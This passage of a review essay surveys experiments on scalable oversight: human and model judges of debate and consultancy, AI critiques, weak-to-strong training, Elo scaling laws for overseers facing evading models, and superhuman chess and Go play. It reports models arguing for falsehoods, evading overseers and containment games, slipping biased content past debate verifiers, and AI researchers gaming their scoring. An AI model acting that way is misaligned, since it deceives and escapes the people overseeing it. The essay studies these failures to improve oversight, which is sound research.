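In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get good answers out of a model that was often wrong. They adapted a design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants try to get reliable work from the model without expert help, and the researchers then mark the results against the experts' answers.

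Ten contractors took part, five on each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions on stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept participants from reading the whole story. Participants could question the model in a chat window and restart the conversation whenever they liked. Each answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

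| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone at its best. They learned to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. In the story task, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

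The results cover only four people per task. The researchers left out one participant from each group who had done better alone than the model (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which nobody overseeing a superhuman system could expect. They were also overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

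The gain on the exam questions may have required very little judging. A participant who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 57.2%, as people did alone. If she instead copied a model that is right 57.2% of the time whenever she didn't know the answer, she would score about 75.6% without evaluating any of its reasoning. That is almost exactly what people scored with the model.

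In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, though harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. The explanation fits the story task less well, because participants could check the model's quotations against the text.

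If people gain mainly by knowing things the model doesn't, the gain will shrink as models learn more. Bowman's model missed more than 40% of the exam questions when asked directly. A person working with one of the 2025 models that *VeRA* tested would find far fewer gaps in the model's knowledge to fill, and would rarely know where those gaps were.

### Debate and consultancy

Debate has a theoretical guarantee for judges who can settle the last disputed point, but ordinary arguments seldom narrow to a point that clear. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested human judges on ordinary arguments, comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

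Nineteen people at New York University, twelve of them from its debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. They debated hard QuALITY questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The debaters had read the story each question was about, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed as genuine. Judges stated how confident they were after each round and decided when to end the debate.

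Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. The debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies, and the average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. Dishonest advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of the adviser. An opponent would have had every reason to quote it. In debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem, in 46% of cases, was that the honest debater had not used the evidence well. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer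 the other.

Debate gave no advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after its debates and 80% after its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at deceiving the judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one.

AI debaters did help in a study released a few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Khan, Hughes and colleagues used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, had it draft each argument sixteen times, and kept the draft that a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges and kept 21 after training and selection. These judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 60% for people with no help. Letting the judges ask questions during a debate made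 no difference.

The judges in this study also had a fair idea of when they might be wrong. Discarding every debate verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. An authority could use such a rule to send doubtful cases for further review. However, Michael and colleagues found that their judges were overconfident when they claimed to be at least 95% sure, as they were right only 88% of the time.

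The judges in both studies did not have the text of the story, but most of them could have answered the questions themselves with an hour to read it, and they could understand the right passage once they saw it. The river official's hydrologists, by contrast, have every page of the dam plan and still cannot say why the whole schedule should work. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their study, noting that future models may surpass their judges in reasoning or other skills. The studies therefore show that two informed opponents can help somebody who lacks information, but they provide little evidence about premise 2, which concerns reasons that people cannot grasp or weigh.

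The judges also had an independent check, because software confirmed each quotation. A debater could select passages but not invent them. Khan and colleagues think that without this check, the dishonest side could make up a different story in which its answer was right. In a debate about the dam plan, the nearest equivalent would be readings from gauges that neither debater controls, but there would be no readings to quote for a flood that has never happened.

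Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real model usually gives the answer it considers most likely. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model that had the full text chose correctly 92.5% of the time, so a person who copied its answers would have done slightly better than the debate judges, assuming both sets of questions were equally hard. If debate gives judges 88% accuracy whatever the model's intentions, copying is the better policy as long as the model's stated answers are right more than 88% of the time. Debate becomes worthwhile when people have reason to fear that the model is dishonest or often wrong.

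Judges also have no prior opinions about what happens in a science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 study, tested debate on disputed factual claims, about which people are likely to have opinions already. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, and debate again did better than consultancy.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In principle, training a model on human approval can make it more convincing without making it more accurate. Khan and colleagues measured a similar effect, mainly with models as judges, by varying how strongly they selected for persuasive arguments. As consultants became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because selection helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. With debaters, selection helped the honest side more, and judges became more accurate.

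Michael and colleagues found that when skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, human judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies, although neither change was statistically significant on its own. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model on human approval raised approval of its answers more than their correctness.

An official who hears only the planner's explanation should therefore be wary of how convincing it is, especially if the developers trained the planner on the approval of people like her. Also hearing an equally skilled opponent would help her only if honest arguments are easier to defend than dishonest ones. That was true for questions about short stories but might not be for questions about rivers.

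Zhang and colleagues describe two other results about explanations. In a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024), explanations written by a language model made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers when the explanation was convincing. More hopefully, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found that when they trained models to write solutions a weaker model could check, people working under time pressure also found the solutions easier to check. What a model learns seems to depend on whether its training rewards work that people can check or work that they merely like.

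### Written critiques

Christiano argued that people can usually confirm a flaw once somebody has pointed it out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a model at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked paid reviewers to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some reviewers worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

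The researchers had asked people to write some of the summaries with a flaw that would be hard to detect, and to record what the flaw was. Reviewers found the flaw 27% of the time working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help.

A reviewer who sees eight complaints might accept some that are false, which would make the help look better than it was. To check this, the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to judge every complaint. The writers considered 71% of the complaints from assisted reviewers valid, compared with 73% from reviewers working alone. With assistance, the number of valid complaints per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. This supports Christiano's view, since the critiques helped people find more real flaws and hardly changed the share of complaints that were false.

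The critiques also made reviewers stricter with the model's own summaries. With critiques, reviewers found faults in 78% of the summaries, compared with 54% when working alone, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Even with help, however, reviewers missed the planted flaw more than half the time. The texts were only a few pages long, so any reviewer could have read one in full and compared it with the summary. The critiques mostly drew attention to flaws that reviewers could have found themselves. The experiment is therefore better evidence about overseeing an AI that produces too much to check than about overseeing one whose reasoning is too hard to follow. If an official had 3,600 gate settings to review, such a model might flag the one that contradicts the safety manual. It would help her less with a flaw she could not understand even after reading the critique.

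Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to detect flaws in an answer with its ability to explain them. They found no clear sign that the gap between these abilities narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may detect flaws that they cannot or do not explain. This is a practical version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. However, larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault.

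### Judges who already know the AI's answer

The judges in the debate experiments did not know which answer the AI itself would have chosen, whereas the river official does, because she has its plan. Recchia and colleagues ran two studies in which participants also knew the AI's answer, using questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. They told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always.

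In the first study, 192 participants recruited online each answered four questions. They first guessed, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each participant's four right. Anyone who copied those answers would have scored 75%.

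Each of the 192 participants saw one question that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, and 72 of them (37.5%) got it right. But to average 71% overall, participants must also have missed about 100 of the 576 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. Doubting the model therefore lost them more correct answers than it gained. As with Lange's doctor, overriding a reliable adviser helps only if the person can tell when the adviser is wrong.

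In 40 of the 72 corrections, participants had noticed contradictions in GPT-3.5's responses or had pieced the right answer together from them. In another 20, GPT-3.5's responses had included arguments for the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants also read arguments by GPT-3.5 for both answers before they questioned it. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and more accurate when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the study did not find that the arguments significantly increased the improvement from first answer to last. A short debate may thus help people catch errors even if it hardly changes their average accuracy, which would matter a great deal if the errors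 were disastrous.

The second study gave people more time and better tools. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They averaged 73% accuracy, and the others averaged 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

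Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but the wrong answers were also meant to be tempting, and even an unbiased person with no legal training could find a web page that seemed to support one. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these participants with people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

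The researchers did recruit ten such people, but outside the randomised trial. They averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small and varied for a firm conclusion, but its results give no sign that reading GPT-4's answer made people with web access more accurate. They also suggest that choosing the right overseer may matter more than improving the procedure.

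These results set a higher standard than the debate experiments did. An oversight method should help people more than reading the model's preferred answer and its reasons. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which a method had met that standard with human judges and a modern frontier model. They used models from 2023. A better model would make fewer errors, so people would have fewer to find and would need to beat the higher score they could get by copying its answers.

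### Judging one step at a time

If nobody can assess a whole argument, an authority might give each step to a different person and combine their verdicts, a method called factored evaluation. Saunders and others tried it in 2020 with judges who each saw a single step. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

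Requiring judges to approve every step of an argument makes it easy to reject a sound one. If judges correctly approve a sound step 90% of the time, a sound ten-step argument passes only 35% of the time (0.9^10). With three judges per step and a majority vote, each sound step passes 97.2% of the time and the whole argument 75% of the time, if the judges' mistakes are independent. If all three find the same step confusing for the same reason, the extra judges add little.

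A judge who sees only one step may also be unable to tell whether it fits the others, which was the hydrologists' problem with the dam plan. Factored evaluation makes each task small enough for a person to understand, but someone must still check that together the steps prove the conclusion.

### When the verdict is correct but the debate does more

The debate experiments counted a debate as a success if the judge picked the right answer. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a judge can reach the right verdict and still take away other things from the debate. A debater usually has many accurate ways to win, because it can choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

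The argument uses a mathematical model in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any report that seems inaccurate. The verifier settles a challenge by taking samples, so it has to allow a small margin of error. A debater can shift its reports slightly within that margin and still win. The pattern of its reports then carries information about a second question that the debate was not supposed to address. Each round may reveal very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

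Holland and colleagues measure how much an observer could learn from the transcript about that second question. They do not measure whether people would change their minds, so their result does not show that honest debates mislead human judges. It does identify an effect that the human trials could not have detected. The official might correctly conclude from a debate that the plan will keep the valley dry, and also change their mind about sacrificing the three farms. Michael's and Khan's scoring would have recorded only the conclusion about the valley.

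As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for small discrepancies that persist over many rounds, as well as large ones in a single round. This gives a debater less room to be biased in one direction, but it gives the verifier more work. Experimenters could test for the effect in people by asking judges about related matters before and after a debate.

### What a known answer allows researchers to test

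To report accuracy, researchers need to know the right answers. Careful readers supplied them for the stories, examiners for MMLU, and specialists for the questions on law, medicine and Lojban. The people who planted flaws in the summaries knew where the flaws were. In every case, then, some human had mastered the task, and the experiments measured how closely a less informed person could approach that standard. None of the experiments had a judge assess work beyond the ability of the best human experts.

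Failures in these experiments probably carry over to harder cases better than successes do. If people cannot improve on GPT-4's answers to contract law questions, which a textbook answers and a lawyer could explain, there is little reason to expect them to improve on a far better system's answers to questions that no lawyer can answer. A success might depend on something that harder cases lack, such as a genuine quotation or an opponent who can find the flaw. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to test whether a method keeps working as problems get harder and models more capable. If accuracy fell slowly as the gap widened within the human range, there would be some reason to hope that it would not collapse just beyond that range.

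Bowman and colleagues describe the eventual aim as a method that people can use correctly at the first attempt, with no expert to check the results. *UQ* (2025) shows what judging is like without an answer key. It put unsolved questions to AI models and used an automatic screen, which rejected most of the answers. Experts or the people who had asked the questions then tried to check the answers that passed, which covered 144 questions. They reached a verdict on 91 of these questions and found most of the answers wrong.

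These judges could tell that many answers were wrong without a solution to compare them with. This is evidence against the strong reading of premise 1, at least for rejecting bad answers. However, the task required experts, and 53 of the questions remained without a verdict. It is also unknown how many wrong answers the experts accepted, because nobody has a list of the right ones.

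## Experiments with weaker models as overseers

Researchers can use a weak AI model in place of the human overseer to study what happens as the gap in ability between overseer and AI widens. They can pair the weak model first with a slightly stronger model and then with a much stronger one, and repeat each pairing many times. An experiment with human judges shows how one group of people oversees one model, so to widen the gap researchers would have to recruit different people or wait for better models.

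The results apply to human overseers only by analogy, but more directly to a developer who uses a trusted, weaker model to monitor a stronger one.

### Measuring the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, oversees the other, called Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. If the Guard has rating E_G and Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

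1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the overseer's chance of winning is one half. When the overseer is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. It wins about 24% of games when it is 200 points behind and about 1% when it is 800 behind.

Each model gets two ratings in every game, one for overseeing and one for evading, because it may be better at one than the other. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, using its Chatbot Arena rating as a rough measure. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

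They expected a model's rating in a game to follow a curve with three parts. Below some level of general ability, the model can't really play, so its rating stays at a floor. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until it reaches a ceiling, where the model already plays as well as the game allows.

A simple counting game shows why there can be a ceiling. Two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because they can bring the total to 21 whatever the opponent adds. By the same reasoning, the earlier totals to aim for are 1, 6 and 11. Once a model has found this strategy, more intelligence won't improve its play. The models' results roughly fitted the curve, though less well for the weaker models.

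If people can do a task as well as it can be done, a superintelligence has no advantage over them at that task, even if it is far better at others. Operating thirty dams through a flood season presumably leaves much more room for skill than counting to 21.

The overseer's chance of winning also depends on how steeply ratings in a game rise with general ability. Suppose equally able models are evenly matched in some game, and each point of general ability adds only half a point to a model's rating in it. An overseer 400 points behind in general ability is then 200 points behind in the game, so it wins 24% of the time instead of 9%.

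### Four games and oversight in steps

Engels and colleagues then fitted these curves to four games meant to resemble real oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Estimated success across a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
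| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group of six | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program hides a deliberate fault | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI contained in a simulated company | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next one. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

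Dividing a gap into steps doesn't always help. Suppose equally able models are evenly matched, and game ratings rise point for point with general ability. A single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points when the two sides are equally able, a single step across the gap succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, the overseer is 200 points ahead in each, so each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Using three equal steps would lower the overall success rate slightly, to 56%.

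For each game, Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate with the best number of steps, but they did not run any of these chains. Their fourteen models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the widest gap they could observe was 274 points. They got the figures for 400 points by extending the fitted lines, assuming that no model reaches a ceiling.

Debate's 51.7% at this gap is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games, so comparing the raw scores makes debate look better than it is.

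Much of the spread in success rates may therefore come from how the games are scored. The slopes are better evidence that the gap depends on the domain. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In the code game, general ability helped the opponent far more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked. Overseers caught working faults about equally often whichever model had written them. The same difference in general ability can affect an overseer's chances very differently in different domains, which is a reason to reject a version of premise 2 that names no domain. But the estimated success rate generally fell as the gap in general ability grew, so these games don't suggest that a weak overseer can keep up indefinitely.

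Even a much better success rate might not be enough if developers have to repeat the process. If a chain succeeds 99% of the time and each new system needs its own, the chance that none has failed drops to one half after 69 systems. Engels and colleagues compare such risks with those of nuclear reactors, for which the American goal is a yearly chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000.

### Weak judges on nine kinds of question

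In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions. These covered a wider range of tasks than the human trials, which had relied on hiding a story from the judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

In three of the sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. Debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was without help. Giving the judge the article improved accuracy more than debate did, even for weak judges.

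Five other sets covered subjects such as science, mathematics and logic, and the judge had all the information the debaters had. Debate helped little on these sets. Of the two middling judges, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than when it answered alone, and the other showed no significant difference. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters. Debate therefore helped much more reliably when judges lacked information than when they lacked skill.

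Debate beat consultancy throughout. Kenton and colleagues also tested a fairer version of consultancy, in which the adviser argued for the answer it chose itself. Zhang and colleagues note that this is much like a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The adviser chose correctly on between 71% and 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the adviser, judges caught many more of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. On questions with a hidden article, adding the opponent lowered overall accuracy.

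Kenton and colleagues also examined twelve debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the judge, had chosen the wrong side. In eleven, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not make use of this. This counts somewhat against Christiano's view that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, though a careful person might well have followed the correction. It also shows that a judge can fail without any capability gap, since the same model was both arguing and judging.

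*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a design with two consultants and a judge who may be weaker than both. Its theory assumes that when the consultants end up agreeing, the judge almost always accepts their answer. Such a judge would miss nearly every error the consultants shared.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's judgements

In these experiments, the overseer judges a stronger model's work. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* instead used a weak overseer's judgements to train the stronger model, and tested whether that model could learn what the overseer was trying to reward. This would get around premise 4, because nobody would have to assess each of the stronger model's later decisions.

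The method starts with a small model that has learned a task from correct answers. This weak supervisor labels new examples, making some mistakes, and a much larger model trains on those labels. For comparison, the researchers also train a second copy of the larger model on correct answers. They then calculate what share of the gap between the supervisor's score and this comparison model's score is closed by training on the weak labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the comparison model 90% and the model trained on weak labels 75%, the share is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or one half.

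The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors, even though their training had rewarded them for copying the supervisors' labels, including the mistakes. OpenAI's explanation is that a large model has already learned much of what it needs from earlier training on text, so the labels only have to bring that knowledge out. Larger models were also less likely than smaller ones to repeat the supervisor's mistakes.

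How much the weak labels recovered depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 language tasks, the smallest supervisor recovered about 25% of the gap to the largest model. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the larger model for being confident in its own answers.
- On chess puzzles, the share was above 40% for some small gaps but close to zero for the smallest supervisors.
- When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the share was usually around 10%.

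The last result is the most discouraging, because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on such predictions.

OpenAI also ran an experiment with the kind of chain that Engels and colleagues studied only through calculations. It passed labels from a small model to a larger one through two models of intermediate size. This improved the chess results considerably, but helped only a little on language tasks and not at all with predicting people's preferences. As in the calculations, the benefit of dividing the gap into smaller steps depended on the domain.

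Later work has explained these results and tried to improve on them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that the stronger model is limited mainly by the quality of its weak supervisor and by the risk of training so long that it learns the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI had seen performance decline with longer training when the gap between the two models was large.

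In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days improving the method on a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude then reached 97% after five more days of work, which cost about $18,000. Anthropic found that these AI researchers sometimes gamed the scoring in ways nobody had anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the improvement disappeared in production. The AI researchers could also test their ideas on a server that scored the results, but people supervising a superhuman system would have no such score for the most important tasks.

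### Checking answers with a model of equal size

A verifier that is no larger than the model it checks may still have learned different things. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question and measured how much probability a second model gave to the words of that answer. An answer given a low probability is more likely to be wrong.

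On MMLU, the collection of exam questions that Bowman's contractors also used, a wrong answer was more surprising to the verifier than a right one in about 73% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and the answering model's uncertainty about its own answer gave about 60%. The size of the verifier's accuracy advantage over the answering model made no detectable difference. The best results came from pairs of similarly sized models trained by different developers.

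However, models of the same size could still differ in ability. In one of the most successful pairs, both models had seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but the verifier got 72% of the questions right and the answering model only 56%.

On TriviaQA's trivia questions, a more capable verifier did help. Pairs with a large gap in accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small one. One nearly equal pair scored 42%, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar size often lack the same facts, so neither is surprised by the other's mistakes. This is Goldman's problem of a second expert who shares the first one's errors. On school mathematics problems, there was no clear trend.

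The mathematics problems do provide some support for premise 1. When Gorbett and Jana asked the verifier whether an answer was correct, its judgements separated wrong answers from right ones in only 60% of comparisons. When the verifier solved the problem itself and they compared the two answers, the figure rose to 90%. The second method worked much better for these models, but an overseer who can't solve the problem can't use it.

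Gorbett and Jana did not test a verifier less accurate than the model it checked. Their results suggest that an overseer with different knowledge can sometimes replace a more capable one, but not that a weaker overseer would be enough.

### Whether the results apply to people

Weak and strong models learn from much the same text, which probably made some of these results too optimistic and others too pessimistic. OpenAI's larger models had already been trained on human writing about many of the tasks, so weak labels only had to bring out what the models had learned from it. A superhuman planner's best ideas about rivers would not appear in any such text and might be harder to bring out. OpenAI did find that the method worked on images with a model whose earlier training used no labels, but this was a single small test. In error detection, shared training puts the overseer at a disadvantage.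 A hydrologist who has spent years on the river might notice a mistake that two similar AI systems would both miss.

OpenAI also warns that a future AI may be able to imitate its human supervisors more easily than the larger models could imitate smaller ones. The dam planner might then learn to predict what the official will approve, as in the diamond example. The larger models' tendency not to copy a small model's mistakes is therefore weak evidence that an AI would not copy the official's.

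People also have no obvious place on Engels's curves. We can't infer the official's success rate from a Chatbot Arena score, and she can do things the weak models could not, such as visit a dam or spend a month on one decision. Kenton and colleagues found that neither longer debates nor reasoning before answering helped their judges, but both might help a person. They suspect that their judges had learned mainly to answer questions directly, and that training them to judge debates would improve the judges' results.

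Developers had trained most of the opponent models to be helpful and honest, and the researchers then told them to argue for a falsehood or evade an overseer. A system that had learned to deceive during training might be much harder to oversee. All the models in these games were also far less capable than the best systems of 2026, and a linear trend fitted to weak models may not hold for stronger ones.

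None of the experiments tested an overseer that lacked the concepts to understand the result. The weak models could read the questions and the possible answers, even when they couldn't tell which was right. The chess results come closest, since the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, but those models may simply have been bad at chess.

Researchers could test this more directly by training a small model on text with every mention of infection removed, then having it oversee a model that knows about infection and is trying to save an ant colony. If the overseer could still tell good plans from bad based on whether the ants would live, that would support the view that people can judge unfamiliar options by their effects on things they already value. If it rejected the antifungal, it would repeat the ants' mistake in Conitzer's fifth memoir.

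## Fields in which AI already outperforms people

AI systems already outperform the best human experts in a few fields. These fields offer direct evidence about premise 2, the claim that a superhuman AI decides for reasons that no human can grasp or weigh as well as it does. They also show what people can still judge after an AI surpasses them.

### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs have since become far stronger than any human player. Anyone who knows the rules can still see who won a game. A rating based on a few hundred games measures a program's strength within days and with little effort. Explaining why a program's move was good is much harder, and if premise 2 is true, there should be moves that nobody can explain.

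AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that its network had developed many of the concepts human players use (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Some of its reasons were therefore already familiar to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

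AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations and rates one highest. The researchers compared positions in the top-rated continuation with positions in lower-rated ones. They looked for a set of weights on these numbers, with as few weights as possible, that gave the top-rated continuation a higher score at every step. Each set of weights represented a candidate concept, something the top-rated continuation had more of than the alternatives.

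The researchers then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. To see whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. To see whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from grandmasters' games. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 in every 1,000.

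Each grandmaster first attempted a set of puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, without any names or explanations for the concepts, and attempted a new set. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7, and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king enough that AlphaZero could later sacrifice its queen and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. A strong player can follow this once they have been shown it, though it breaks the usual rule against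 trading a queen for less valuable pieces.

The study shows that people can learn some superhuman ideas, which is evidence against the strongest reading of premise 2. It does not show that they can learn most of them, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable and taught them to some of the best players alive. After the lesson, the grandmasters still missed more than half of the moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measured agreement with the program. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and add that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general.

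### Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Simpson's *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* describes the best-known move of the match, the 37th of the second game, when AlphaGo placed a stone where professionals had learned not to. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move once in 10,000 times. Fan Hui, a professional who was acting as a judge, at first thought the move was bad. He later explained that it had made all the earlier stones work together.

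Experts could see the point of the move after watching its effects, but they would probably have rejected it if it had been offered as advice. Simpson calls this combination "unpredictable brilliance". In Go, testing a strange move risks no more than losing a game.

Professional Go players now train with AI programs, and their play has changed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly groups of stones and contested areas depended on one another, which allows one move to affect many of them. Since 2016, professionals have left more of these interdependent situations unresolved than earlier players did, which brings their games closer to those of the strongest programs. However, the rise began around 2008, before AlphaGo existed, so AlphaGo cannot explain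 all of it. In balanced positions, human error rates still climbed through the late middlegame, while those of a mixed group of programs seemed to stay low. Players have apparently learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

A Go program's long record of beating people turned out to be poor evidence of how it plays in unusual positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, they produced a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated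 its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the records of these games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost any opponent.

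KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. If such a ring appeared in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, a record of 1,000 games would have a 90% chance of containing none. An opponent who knew the trick could still produce one in almost every game.

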